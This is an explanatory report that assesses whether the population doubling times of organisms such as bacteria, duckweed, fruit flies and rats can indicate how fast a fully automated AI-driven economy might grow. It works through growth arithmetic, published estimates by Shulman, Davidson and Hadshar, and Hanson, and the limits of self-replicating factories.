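# Biological growth rates as a guide to how fast an AI-driven economy could grow

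## What the comparison with living things is meant to show

A population of fruit flies with plenty of food can double in days, and a population of rats in about six weeks. World output, at its recent pace, takes roughly two decades to double. Some researchers use the biological figures as a guide to how fast an economy run by machines could grow. They reason that an organism is a physical system that gathers energy and materials and builds more of itself. If robots, computers and factories could together do the same without human help, they too would multiply, and might one day do so about as quickly as flies or rats.

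In this report, a biological growth anchor is the observed doubling time of an organism's population or biomass, used as a reference point for how fast machines could multiply. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) chose flies and rats as anchors in *The Industrial Explosion*, a short research note that they label rough. It comes from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. The broader idea is older and owes much to Carl Shulman, an independent researcher. Forecasters also speak of "biological anchors" when they use the computation in brains and in evolution to estimate when transformative AI (AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) will arrive. Growth anchors concern only what happens after that date.

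### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows continuously at a rate g per year doubles every 0.693/g years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Size after one year, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.03 |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 1.35 |
| 69% | 1 year | 2 |
| 832% | 1 month | 4,096 |
| about 3,600% | 1 week | about 4.5 quadrillion |

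World output has recently grown at about 3% a year. Economists who discuss explosive growth commonly set the threshold at 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. If output doubled every six weeks, as the rat population does, it would grow roughly 400-fold in a year.

Nobody expects an economy to keep up the fastest of these rates for a whole year, because one that doubled every week would run out of energy and materials on Earth long before then. A doubling time of a week describes how fast an economy grows during some period, not how long that period could last.

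### Why workers limit growth today

Economists divide the main inputs to production into capital and labour. Capital is the machines, factories, power stations, computers and other things people have made for use in production. Labour is the work people do. A society can add to its capital as fast as it is willing to give up consumption for investment, but the human population grows by only about 1% a year, and raising and training a worker takes about two decades.

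Adding capital without adding workers raises output by less and less. *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay by the economist Robin Hanson, put wages at about two-thirds of income in rich countries. With that share, a common textbook assumption is that output is proportional to capital to the power one-third times labour to the power two-thirds. Doubling both inputs then doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 26%. A country that grew by investment alone would need eight times the machinery to double its output, and it would have eight times as much machinery to repair and replace. Output per person has kept rising despite this because technology has improved.

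Full automation would remove the limit. The term means that AI and robots can do every task that production needs, physical and cognitive. Workers are then things that factories build, and the labour supply becomes part of the capital stock. Doubling that stock doubles everything production uses apart from land and raw materials, so in the simplest case it doubles output:

output = A × capital

Here A is the output that each unit of capital yields in a year. Suppose the owners reinvest a share s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year (economists call this depreciation). Capital K then gains s × A × K a year and loses δ × K. Dividing by K gives

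growth rate = s × A − δ

The formula does not include the size of the human population. Growth has become the reproduction of capital, so the question is how quickly a set of machines can produce an equal set.

If a system's capital produces its own value every year (A = 1) and a tenth of that capital wears out annually, reinvesting all output makes the system grow at 0.9 a year and double in about nine months. If the owners reinvest a fifth and consume the rest, it grows at 0.1 a year and doubles in about seven years. The share reinvested can therefore matter as much as the engineering. In a comment under the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of the two writers acknowledged that only about 20% of output is invested today, that their estimates assume 100%, and that doublings would take five times as long at today's share. The slowdown is more than fivefold once machines wear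 out, and it is ninefold in this example.

A fly culture with unlimited food is in effect an economy with a savings share of one, since the flies use everything they eat to stay alive and make more flies. An economy whose owners consumed 80% of its output would need machines five times as productive to grow as fast as one whose owners consumed nothing.

### Shulman's two interviews

Shulman gave the argument its best-known form in two long podcast interviews. In June 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that the interesting quantity is how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment takes to produce another equivalent set. He started with machines. A chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars and does work worth $100 an hour earns back its price in weeks, and a $50,000 robot that does several hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year does so in months. Shulman stressed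 that these are financial returns. Physical copying is harder, because doubling the whole system in a year requires building new factories for that one year's production. After allowing for this, and for the savings he expected from AI and larger scale, he still estimated that the robot population would double in months.

Shulman then cited biology as evidence that doubling times could be shorter than months. Some bacteria divide every 20 to 60 minutes, but only in ideal conditions with abundant food, and the equipment to provide such conditions for a machine would also take time to build. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in a day. Fruit flies can have hundreds of offspring in a few weeks, each with a small brain. Shulman cautioned that these brains grow with random connections, so nobody could copy a trained AI into one like a file onto a chip. He also preferred not to rest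 his case on technology that matches or beats biology, since he thought more widely accepted premises led to many of the same conclusions.

In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman used organisms to show that industry could double quickly once it no longer depended on human workers. He argued that an additional factory is worth less when there are fewer workers to staff it, but that once machines can supply every input, industry can expand at some regular doubling time. As examples of fast growth he cited cyanobacteria (doubling in as little as 12 hours), duckweed (a couple of days) and fruit flies (a hundredfold increase over a matter of weeks), and he remarked that the flies come with little bodies and little computers. The host, Rob Wiblin, took these cases as a lower bound on the possible speed and asked how Shulman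 would judge the actual speed of an economy of silicon and metal. Shulman went back to the prices of chips and robots and to the energy that solar panels return. He thought that with large further improvements, energy production could double every month.

Under the heading "Objection: Speed of doubling time", Wiblin raised the objection that bigger and more complicated organisms multiply more slowly. He guessed that insects can double their numbers in a week or so and mice in a couple of months, and put human population growth at about 4% a year even in very good conditions. An economy that makes computer chips is very complicated and contains a great many kinds of material, so perhaps it would take years to double.

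Shulman accepted that the trend is real and gave two reasons why machines might escape it. First, large animals in the wild get only slightly more energy from food than they spend finding it. They can grow much faster with unlimited feed. Selectively bred chickens, for example, grow far larger in six weeks than a wild adult. Second, humans are delayed further because each child has to learn everything over many years, while engineers can copy a trained AI in full onto every new computer.

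The point about learning is strong. The chicken is a less helpful example because it shows one body growing quickly on feed that farms and mills have produced elsewhere. Wiblin had asked whether the variety of parts and materials slows down the copying of the whole, and neither of Shulman's reasons is an answer to that.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar use "industrial explosion" to mean accelerating physical growth in which automated factories build more automated factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) had used the phrase two months earlier as a section title in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and to move more slowly at first. This is partly because companies have far less data on physical tasks than on office work,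 and partly because building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system.

In the first stage, people with cameras and headsets follow instructions from AI systems with more expertise in the job. Davidson and Hadshar guess that individual workers become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that office workers moving into manual jobs double output again. Together, these gains multiply output by twelve, which they round to ten. This one-time increase implies no lasting growth rate.

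Fully autonomous robot factories come next. A whole array of factories multiplies together, making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no individual robot needs to be able to copy itself. They estimate that this array could double in about a year with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build a very wide range of structures at the atomic scale. Davidson and Hadshar argue that smaller things are faster to build. Bacteria multiply faster than large organisms, and a small object has more surface relative to its volume through which to take in material. They expect doubling times at this stage to reach days or weeks eventually. They use the flies and rats only to estimate this ultimate speed, not growth in the first years of automated industry.

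Davidson and Hadshar chose their animals based on what the machines would have to do. To sustain growth of any value to people, the machines must be able to make the machines that make all the other machines in a modern economy. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build up to anything complex. Davidson and Hadshar therefore looked for the fastest-breeding organisms with brains, which might respond in sophisticated ways to what they sense, and chose fruit flies. Since a fly is weak and not very clever, they added rats as a more conservative case.

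It is fair to ask why the comparison stops at rats, since humans are the only animal that has built a modern economy. Doubling times lengthen from hours to days to weeks as organisms become more capable, and Wiblin's figure of 4% a year for humans implies a doubling time of about 17 years. Excluding humans requires an argument like Shulman's, that learning is the slow part of human reproduction and copied software can skip it. That may well be right, but it means the choice between rats and humans depends on an argument about how machines differ from animals.

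### The argument step by step

Put in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. AI can do all the cognitive work that production needs.
2. Robots and other machines under AI control can do all the physical work.
3. Machines that do all the work can copy the whole productive system, including the mines, power stations and chip plants as well as the robots.
4. Organisms show how fast a complex physical system can copy itself, and some with brains double in days or weeks.
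5. Total output grows in step with the machines.

The conclusion is that at some time after full automation world output could double in weeks, or even days.

Biology supports only the claim about copying speed. Economists who reject the conclusion that an AI-driven economy could grow that fast mostly dispute other parts of the argument. Some doubt that AI will take over most cognitive work. Others think that total output would grow far more slowly than the number of robots, because whatever stayed scarce would limit it. Copying the whole system is also harder than it may sound. A robot factory that buys its chips from a plant it cannot build has not copied the whole system, and it can multiply only as fast as the supply of chips allows.

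Shulman compares people with computers to explain how growth in machines could translate into growth in output. When a country's population doubles and its capital has had time to adjust, output roughly doubles or more than doubles. Doubling the world's computing power has had a much smaller effect. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he put the historical result at about one-fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. He attributes this to computers being able to do only a small portion of the economy's tasks, so adding computing power while everything else stayed the same brought diminishing returns. He expects the fraction to rise to one or more as AI becomes able to replace people in all kinds of work. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the step from machines to output depend heavily on how complete the automation is.

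### Proof, ceiling or forecast

People may cite a biological growth rate as proof that a certain speed of growth is possible, as a ceiling on how fast growth can be, or as a forecast.

Proof is the most secure use. If fruit flies double in days, then physics permits a self-copying system that doubles in days, and the maximum speed for such systems is at least that high. Wiblin had this in mind when he spoke of a lower bound. (The bound is on speed. Stated for the doubling time it becomes an upper bound, since the shortest possible doubling time is no longer than the fly's.)

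Davidson and Hadshar nevertheless describe days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robot doublings could become. Taken literally, this is a mistake, because an existing organism's growth rate shows that such a rate is possible but doesn't rule out faster ones. A reader of the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* made this objection by pointing out that a cheetah's speed doesn't limit how fast robots can move. One of the two writers agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong description. On this revised view, the figure is an estimate of the maximum speed, which could be too low because engineers might outdo evolution, or too high because flies might lack the abilities needed to rebuild an economy.

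The second of those possibilities also weakens the anchor as proof. Flies prove that a system whose only product is more flies can double in days. No organism that multiplies that fast also makes steel, chips and solar panels, or takes instructions about what to make next. The lower bound is therefore firm for copying alone, but no living thing combines copying with general manufacture at that speed, which is what the argument needs.

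The original note did rely to some extent on the idea of a ceiling. Davidson and Hadshar also extrapolate from learning curves, the observed pattern that unit cost falls by a steady fraction each time cumulative production doubles. In their middle calculation, the doubling time falls to a few hours by the time robots have filled the Earth, and in their most aggressive one it falls below a second. Compared with these results, the growth rates of flies and rats seem to restrain the estimate, perhaps sensibly, but this restraint is a judgement about plausibility and doesn't establish a bound.

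Using an anchor as a forecast requires the most additional argument. One would have to show that engineers will find designs as good as the organism's, that owners will reinvest enough for long enough, and roughly when all this will happen. A breeding rate gives no information about any of these. Neither Shulman nor Davidson and Hadshar forecast from animals alone. For the early years, they rely on what factories, robots and chips cost and produce.

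### Hanson's anchor from past growth

Hanson reached similar growth rates without using biology. In his IEEE Spectrum essay, he divides the human past into eras of roughly steady growth. The population of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population about every 900 years, and the output of the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Hanson writes that if another such transition lies ahead, the world economy would soon double in between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by his own factors of 250 and 60 gives slower doubling times of about three weeks and three months. An earlier paper, Hanson (2000), fits two million years of world product with a few exponential modes and finds that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

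Hanson proposes a cause close to Shulman's. He sees human time and attention as the economy's one permanent shortage, and thinks machines that could do most mental work would end it, because factories can make machines far faster than families and schools can raise and train workers.

His anchor has the advantage of being based on total output, or population as a stand-in for it, so it needs no separate step from the number of machines to the size of the economy. Its weakness is the data. Biologists can repeat their counts of flies, but economic history has only two past transitions, and the figures for most of the period are very uncertain. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a later review, concludes that there is "significant ignorance" about growth rates before modern times and finds less reason to expect an explosion than others had supposed.

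Both anchors suggest doubling times of weeks or months. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because the choice of organism alone can move the biological figure from under an hour for bacteria to 17 years for humans.

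## How fast organisms multiply, and what sets their speed

Biologists measure a species' maximum population growth rate by giving it all the food and space it can use and keeping predators away. The table lists doubling times for eight kinds of organism, what doubled in each case, and what the organisms lived on. All of them grew under human care except the reindeer, which ran wild on an Alaskan island that was new to them.

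| Organism | Doubling time | What doubled | Food and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a marine bacterium | 9.4 to 9.8 minutes | Cells | Salty, nutrient-rich broth |
| *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium | About 20 minutes | Cells | Nutrient-rich broth |
| *Synechococcus elongatus* UTEX 2973, a cyanobacterium | About 2 hours | Cells | Bright light, warm water, added carbon dioxide |
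| *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm 1 mm long | 11.4 to 12.1 hours | Individuals | Dense suspension of *E. coli* at 20°C |
| Duckweed, small floating plants | 1.3 to 4.5 days | Living mass | Light and water with dissolved minerals |
| Fruit fly | 2.3 to 4.1 days | Individuals | Laboratory food at 25 to 29°C |
| Norway rat | 46 days | Individuals | Ample food, favourable conditions |
| Reindeer | 4.3 years | Individuals | Wild lichens and other plants |

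The two bacteria grow fast partly because of their food. *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens* reports a doubling time of 9.4 minutes for the marine species in complex media, less than half that of *E. coli*. Complex media are broths of ready-made amino acids, vitamins and other molecules, usually from yeast or meat, so the bacterium has to make far fewer molecules itself. On just glucose and salts, *E. coli* takes about an hour to double. *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality* gives 9.8 minutes for the marine species and notes that researchers have seen such speeds mainly on complex media and only for short periods.

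Cyanobacteria and duckweed build themselves from water, carbon dioxide, minerals and light, without needing material made by other organisms. Duckweed fronds are mostly photosynthetic tissue, bud off copies of themselves, and grow no wood or deep roots. One species, *Wolffia microscopica*, doubled in 29 hours, slightly faster than the range in the table, but its speed depended strongly on the nutrient solution. Duckweed grows much more slowly in less favourable conditions. *Growth Variation Among Thai Duckweed Species Under Axenic Conditions*, a 2026 study of four species, reports doubling times from about 4 to 28 days. *Duckweed (Wolffia globosa, Wolffia arrhiza, and Lemna minor) as novel therapeutic food*, a review from the same year, gives 4 to 5 days for duckweed in bodies of water. Shulman's figure of a couple of days therefore fits vigorous species in good laboratory conditions.

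Davidson and Hadshar chose fruit flies as the fastest-breeding organisms with brains, but the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* may be a faster example. For *Life cycle and population growth rate of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Muschiol, Schroeder and Traunspurger (2009) kept 141 worms singly in hanging drops of gel full of bacteria and counted 39,075 offspring. Worms from a strain that laboratories had bred for about 60 years doubled their numbers in 12.1 hours, and worms from a strain recently taken from a German compost heap did so in 11.4. *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, many of them clustered in its head. If that cluster counts as a brain, the fastest-breeding organism with a brain doubles its numbers in about half a day. But a fruit fly may already be too simple to rebuild an economy, and a worm with 302 nerve cells is a much weaker candidate.

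### Calculating a growth rate from births and deaths

A bacterium splits in two, so the time between divisions is the doubling time. Animals have to grow up before they breed, and they then have offspring over a period of days or years. Biologists combine survival and births at each age in the Euler–Lotka equation, which carries the names of the mathematician Leonhard Euler and of Alfred Lotka, who applied it to human populations:

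sum over all ages x of e^(−rx) × l(x) × m(x) = 1

Here l(x) is the share of females that survive to age x, m(x) is the average number of daughters a female has at that age, and r is the growth rate. The factor e^(−rx) reduces the weight of later births, much as an interest rate reduces the present value of later payments. By the time a mother reaches age x, the population is e^(rx) times as large as it was at her birth, so one more daughter adds a smaller fraction to it. The equation usually can't be solved for r directly, so biologists try different values until the sum comes to 1. This r applies to a population with a stable mix of ages and unlimited room to grow.

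Biologists at the University of Washington did this for fruit flies descended from a stock caught in an apple orchard. At 25°C the flies took 9.8 days to develop from egg to adult. During the nine days of the experiment, each female laid enough eggs to produce 79.2 daughters on average, and her average age when she laid them was 16.0 days, counted from when she was an egg herself. If she had laid all of them at exactly that age and all had survived, the equation would reduce to

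79.2 × e^(−16.0r) = 1

r = ln(79.2) / 16.0 = 4.37 / 16.0 = 0.273 per day

The doubling time is then 0.693/0.273, or 2.5 days. Using the actual laying dates raises r slightly, to 0.28, because the eggs laid before day 16 gain more weight in the calculation than the later ones lose. At 29°C, r was 0.30 and the doubling time was 2.3 days.

These figures contain two errors that work in opposite directions. The biologists started counting three or four days after the females became adults, so they missed the earliest eggs and made the rate too low. They also assumed that every egg survived, which made the rate too high. *Comparative Developmental Times and Laboratory Life Tables* (Lin, Zhai and colleagues, 2014) reports slower growth at 25°C. The flies in that study had 38.2 offspring on average and a generation time of 21.3 days, which gives a rate of 0.17 per day and a doubling time of 4.1 days.

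### Checking the fly and rat figures

In a footnote to *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar put the fly's doubling time at about one day. They assume that flies at 29°C become adults in seven days and that each female lays 100 eggs a day from the first day of adulthood, so two flies become 202 in eight days. Their arithmetic is sound, since the Euler–Lotka equation gives a doubling time of about 1.1 days under the same assumptions if half the eggs are female and none die.

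The footnote's assumptions combine the best value for each trait. The orchard flies at 29°C took 8.3 days to develop and laid about 168 eggs in nine days, far fewer than the 900 they would have laid at 100 a day. Measured doubling times are therefore two to four times as long as the footnote's. The life tables still support the main text's weaker claim that fruit fly populations can double in days.

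The rat figure is better supported. Davidson and Hadshar give a doubling time of about six weeks, citing an Indian school textbook. Pianka, in *Population Growth and Regulation*, lists a maximum rate of 0.015 per day for the Norway rat, which implies a doubling time of 46 days, or 6.6 weeks. A model answer published by the Indian tutoring company Allen gives 0.015 for the rat and 0.0205 for India's human population in 1981 without units, so people appear to multiply faster than rats. The rat's rate is per day and the human rate is per year, so the rats multiply more than 250 times as fast.

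Rats in good conditions could probably double their numbers in less than 46 days. If a female raised four daughters every 30 days, starting at 90 days old, and there were no deaths, the equation would give a doubling time of about 30 days.

Pianka's figure for humans, 0.0003 per day, is harder to accept. At that rate, a population grows 11% a year and doubles in a little over six years. Given his generation time of 7,000 days, each woman would need about eight surviving daughters. Wiblin's estimate of 4% a year is safer to use.

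### Why early breeding matters more than many offspring

The two fly experiments show that shortening the generation time by a quarter speeds up growth more than doubling the number of offspring does. Lin and colleagues' flies produced 38 offspring each, with a generation time of 21.3 days and a doubling time of 4.1 days. If they had produced 79 offspring each, like the orchard flies, with the same generation time, their doubling time would have been 3.4 days. With 38 offspring and a generation time of 16.0 days, it would have been 3.0 days.

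A population's growth rate r is approximately ln(R)/T, where R is the number of daughters a female has in her lifetime and T is the generation time. Halving T doubles the growth rate. Because R enters only through its logarithm, a female with 50 daughters would need 2,500 to have the same effect.

Biologists who study aphids use a shortcut based on the same relationship. They measure the time in days, d, from an aphid's birth to its first offspring, then count the young, M, it produces in the next d days. *Simple estimation of intrinsic increase rates for aphids and tetranychid mites* gives the formula r = 0.74 × ln(M)/d and checks it against life tables for four aphids under eight sets of conditions. If each aphid starts breeding at eight days and has 50 young in the next eight, the population would double every 1.9 days. Having 100 young instead would cut the doubling time to 1.6 days.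 Starting at four days and having 50 young in the next four would cut it to just under one day.

In the roundworm experiment, worms of the older laboratory strain laid 291 fertile eggs on average. The shares below are each batch of eggs' contribution to the sum in the Euler–Lotka equation, calculated from Muschiol and colleagues' counts at the measured growth rate of 1.375 per day.

| Age of the worm | Fertile eggs | Share of the sum |
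|---|---|---|
| Up to 86.5 hours | 55 | 56% |
| 92.5 to 110.5 hours | 116 | 36% |
| 116.5 to 128.5 hours | 71 | 7% |
| 137.5 hours and later | 48 | 1% |

The first fifth of the eggs accounts for more than half of the sum. If the worms stopped laying after 128.5 hours, they would have a sixth fewer offspring, but their growth rate would barely fall.

Rapid growth also keeps a population young. If a fruit fly population grew at 0.28 per day, doubling every 2.5 days, and no flies died, only about 6% of them would be adults at any time. The rest would be eggs, larvae and pupae, which cannot yet breed.

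### The ribosome limit in bacteria

Before a bacterium divides, it has to make a second set of everything it contains. Most of its working parts are proteins, and ribosomes make all of its proteins by joining amino acids into chains. Ribosomes themselves contain protein, so the cell must also use its ribosomes to make more ribosomes.

An *E. coli* ribosome contains roughly 7,500 amino acids and a larger mass of RNA. At full speed, a ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second, so it needs about six minutes to make the protein for another ribosome. If ribosomes made nothing else, their number would grow at a rate of one-sixth per minute and double in a little over four minutes.

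No cell could live that way, because it also needs enzymes to process food, proteins to carry nutrients across its membrane, and much else. Only a share of the protein-making effort can go into ribosomes, so

growth rate = share spent on ribosomes / 6 minutes

If ribosomes make up one-fifth of the cell's protein, the doubling time is 0.693 × 6/0.2, or about 21 minutes, close to what *E. coli* achieves in rich broth. On glucose and salts the cell must make its own amino acids, so it puts more of its protein into the enzymes for that job and less into ribosomes, and it grows more slowly. The formula has the same form as the one for a fully automated economy, with ribosomes in place of capital.

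To double in 9.4 minutes, the marine bacterium *V. natriegens* would have to spend about 44% of its effort on making ribosomes, if they worked at the same speed as those of *E. coli*. *Is faster always better?*, a comparison of the two species, reports that *V. natriegens* has at least 13 copies of the gene cluster for ribosomal RNA, while *E. coli* has 7. Extra copies let a cell produce ribosomal RNA faster. The difference fits the idea that the supply of ribosomes limits growth, but it doesn't show whether *V. natriegens* spends a larger share of its effort on ribosomes or gets more work out of each one.

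The time needed to copy DNA limits growth less than one might expect. *E. coli* takes about 40 minutes to copy its DNA, yet it can double in about 20 minutes because it starts the next round of copying before the last one has finished. A newborn cell therefore inherits DNA that is already partly copied for its own daughters.

Temperature affects all of these processes because chemical reactions run faster at higher temperatures. The orchard flies took 21.8 days to develop at 18°C, more than twice as long as at 25°C, and their population took nearly 6 days to double instead of 2.5. Heat helps only up to a point, and many fruit fly stocks suffer at 29°C, although the orchard flies did not.

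### How growth slows with body size

Across species, the maximum growth rate falls with roughly the quarter power of body mass. A species 10,000 times as heavy as another multiplies about one-tenth as fast.

Energy use partly explains why larger animals take longer to multiply. An animal's total energy use rises with roughly the three-quarter power of its mass, so a gram of elephant uses much less energy per day than a gram of mouse. If an animal builds tissue in proportion to the energy it uses, the time it needs to build its own mass is proportional to its mass divided by its energy use, so that time rises with roughly the one-quarter power of mass. Biologists still disagree about why energy use follows this pattern.

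A 300-gram rat is 300,000 times as heavy as a 1-milligram fruit fly. The quarter power of 300,000 is about 23, so the rule predicts that the rat's doubling time is about 23 times the fly's 2.5 days, or about 58 days, which is not far from the measured 46. An *E. coli* cell weighs about a billionth as much as a fly, and scaling up its doubling time of 20 minutes predicts 2.5 days for the fly, which matches the orchard flies.

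The rule does much worse for the elephant. An elephant is about 13,000 times as heavy as a rat, and the quarter power of 13,000 is about 11, so the rule predicts a doubling time of about 16 months. But an elephant is pregnant for 22 months and nearly always has a single calf. If a female has her first calf at 12 and another every four years, half the calves are female, and all survive, the Euler–Lotka equation gives growth of about 6% a year and a doubling time of about 11 years, about eight times the prediction. For a 100-kilogram reindeer, the rule predicts a little over six months, but the Alaskan herd took 4.3 years to double, also about eight times as long.

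Extrapolating from the rat overstates how fast large mammals multiply, because rats have big litters and breed young. Growth rates also vary widely among small animals. Pianka lists beetles that infest stored food with doubling times from 6 days to nearly 4 months. The 17-year cicada weighs about a gram, far less than a rat, but its listed rate implies a doubling time of almost two years because it spends so long underground before it breeds. The quarter-power rule describes a trend across an enormous range of sizes, and an individual species can differ from it by a factor of ten or more. What the trend implies for machines depends on whether the causes of slow growth in large animals also apply to them.

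### Why populations in nature rarely grow this fast

A single *V. natriegens* cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If it and its descendants kept doubling every 9.4 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than 21 hours. Long before that, real populations run short of food or space, or predators, disease and bad weather kill them.

A population that neither grows without limit nor dies out must have an average growth rate close to zero over long periods. Each female then leaves, on average, one daughter that lives to breed. A wild fruit fly that laid as many eggs as the orchard flies would lose 78 of her 79 daughters before they could breed.

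The simplest model of this slowdown is the logistic equation:

growth rate per individual = r × (1 − N/K)

Here r is the maximum growth rate, N is the number of individuals, and K is the carrying capacity, the number of individuals the environment can support. A population at a tenth of its carrying capacity grows at 90% of its maximum rate. At half its capacity it grows at half its maximum rate, and at full capacity it stops growing. Crowding can reduce births as well as increase deaths. Great tits in an English wood, for example, laid fewer eggs per nest in years when more pairs were breeding. Other losses have little to do with crowding. For example, commercial fish catches at Matagorda in Texas fell by 94% after a sudden mass die-off.

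In 1911, people brought 25 reindeer to Saint Paul Island, off Alaska. By 1938 the island's 41 square miles held more than 2,000, an 80-fold increase in 27 years, or a doubling time of 4.3 years. The herd had by then badly overgrazed the lichens it fed on. The population collapsed, and in 1950 people could find only eight animals. Pianka reports a similar rise and fall on Saint Matthew Island between 1944 and 1966.

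The logistic equation predicts that such a herd would level off. It assumes that the carrying capacity stays fixed and that animals respond to crowding without delay, and neither was true on Saint Paul. The reindeer were eating lichen that had built up over many years and grew back slowly. While this stock lasted, it supported far more animals than its yearly growth could, and eating it reduced the number the island could feed afterwards.

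Growth is slower still for life on Earth as a whole. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and plants and algae add roughly 100 billion tonnes a year after meeting their own energy needs. Even if nothing died, decayed or ate anything else, the total would take more than five years to double at that pace. In practice, death and decay return nearly all the new carbon to the air, water and soil each year, so the total hardly changes. Duckweed doubles in days when it has open water, but most of the world's living mass is in forests. Trees there already shade one another, and much of their mass is wood, which captures no light.

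Crowding also influences how fast species evolve to breed. In an empty habitat, natural selection favours organisms that produce as many young as possible as early as possible. In a full one, as Pianka explains, it often favours organisms that have fewer, larger offspring that can compete, and that spend more energy maintaining their bodies. A species may therefore have a slow maximum growth rate because it has long lived in crowded places, where breeding faster would have brought little advantage.

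## Whether the speed of organisms says anything about machines

Organisms and factories both take in energy and material, and both could in principle use them to make more of themselves. Biological growth rates are informative about industry only to the extent that this similarity holds. Critics can point out that organisms and factories differ in what they start from, how much of their own copying they do, what else they make, how big they are and how their designs came about. Defenders of the comparison have a reply to each point, though some are much better than others.

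### Starting from food or from rock

A fruit fly larva eats yeast and rotting fruit, which already contain the amino acids, fats and vitamins it needs. A factory that built itself from scratch would have to dig up rock, crush it and break strong chemical bonds to free the metals. A reader of the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* argued that this difference explains much of the gap in speed. The reader gave rough figures for the energy needed, about 1 megajoule per kilogram to build an organism from ready-made molecules and about 100 to build industrial machinery.

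Duckweed and cyanobacteria are counterexamples, because they double in days or hours without ready-made food. Their main ingredient, carbon dioxide, is also very dilute. It makes up about 0.04% of the air, so a plant has to take the carbon out of more than two tonnes of air to make one kilogram of dry matter.

Engineers have made a similar calculation for a factory that builds itself from lunar soil. In the summer of 1980, a team at the University of Santa Clara designed one for NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). For each chemical element, the team worked out how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of new factory:

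extraction ratio = element's share of the factory / (its share of the soil × fraction recovered)

If an element makes up 1% of the factory and 0.1% of the soil, and the process recovers 93% of it, building the factory requires nearly 11 times its mass in soil. The element that requires the most soil determines the total, because the factory can extract the others from the same soil. The team tried three assumptions about what the machines would contain.

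| Assumed composition of the machines | Elements | Soil per kilogram of factory |
|---|---|---|
| Materials the US used in 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Non-fuel resources the US used in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The team's own factory design | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90% of the factory's mass. Nearly all the remaining digging is for a few rare elements, and the team's design does well because it avoids most of them.

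Dilution alone therefore doesn't distinguish plants from factories, since duckweed grows despite a dilution ratio of over 2,000. The difference is that air and water flow to the plant, while a factory has to move, grind and heat solids. At the team's nominal power of 1.7 megawatts, the lunar factory would use about 540 megajoules of electricity for each kilogram it added to itself. A kilogram of dry duckweed contains about 17 megajoules, although the plant absorbs many times that much energy as light.

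Duckweed grows fast without ready-made food, so fast growth does not require it. Duckweed is weaker evidence about how fast machines could grow from ore, because it does not build itself from minerals in rock. Davidson and Hadshar observe in a footnote that the human body consists of abundant elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, so robots might one day be made of them too. Such robots would share duckweed's advantage, but today's industry depends on steel, copper and silicon.

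### Copying the whole factory

Closure is the share of a self-copying system's parts, materials and energy that the system can make for itself. *Catalytic Buffering for Optimal Scheduling of Self-Replication* (2014) explains the idea by comparing a cell to a production line that turns raw material into its own machines instead of some other product. When every machine has finished its work, there are two of each.

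Few factories come close to closure. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc planned to open in 1980, where robots would make other robots with only 100 human supervisors. Such a plant would still depend on steelworks, chip makers and power stations elsewhere. The RepRap, a 3D printer that hobbyists use to print parts for more printers, is further from closure. Its first version could print half of its plastic parts but none of its metal parts or electronics, according to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016).

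A doubling time means little unless we know what the system receives from outside. The mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine floating among spare parts, which picks out the ones it needs, joins them together and copies its instructions into the new machine. Someone else has already done most of the manufacturing. The NASA team's extreme example is a robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot, so its numbers could double in seconds.

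Flies and rats are not fully closed either. Neither can make all of its own amino acids, and flies also cannot make sterols, so both depend on other organisms. Engineers call the parts that a self-copying factory would have to import "vitamin parts", borrowing the word from nutrition.

The lunar factory is a serious attempt to design a machine system without such imports. Its "seed" would weigh 100 tonnes and spread into a disc 120 metres across. Robots would strip-mine the soil and pave the ground with melted rock. Inside, chemical plants would separate the elements, workshops would cast and cut parts, and other robots would assemble them under a roof of solar cells. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, stress that the team aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, but not necessarily in information, since people on Earth might direct some of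 the work. The seed included a chip plant, estimated at 7 tonnes. A single lithography machine for the most advanced chips weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the whole seed, although a lunar factory might manage with much cruder chips.

The study's team assumed a copying time of one year, then estimated what a factory would need to make 100 tonnes of its own components in that time. The estimates ranged from 63 to 146 tonnes of equipment and from 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts of power. They are for a working year, which takes two calendar years in the team's growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle during the two-week lunar night. The design therefore doubles every two calendar years, after a first working year of setting up.

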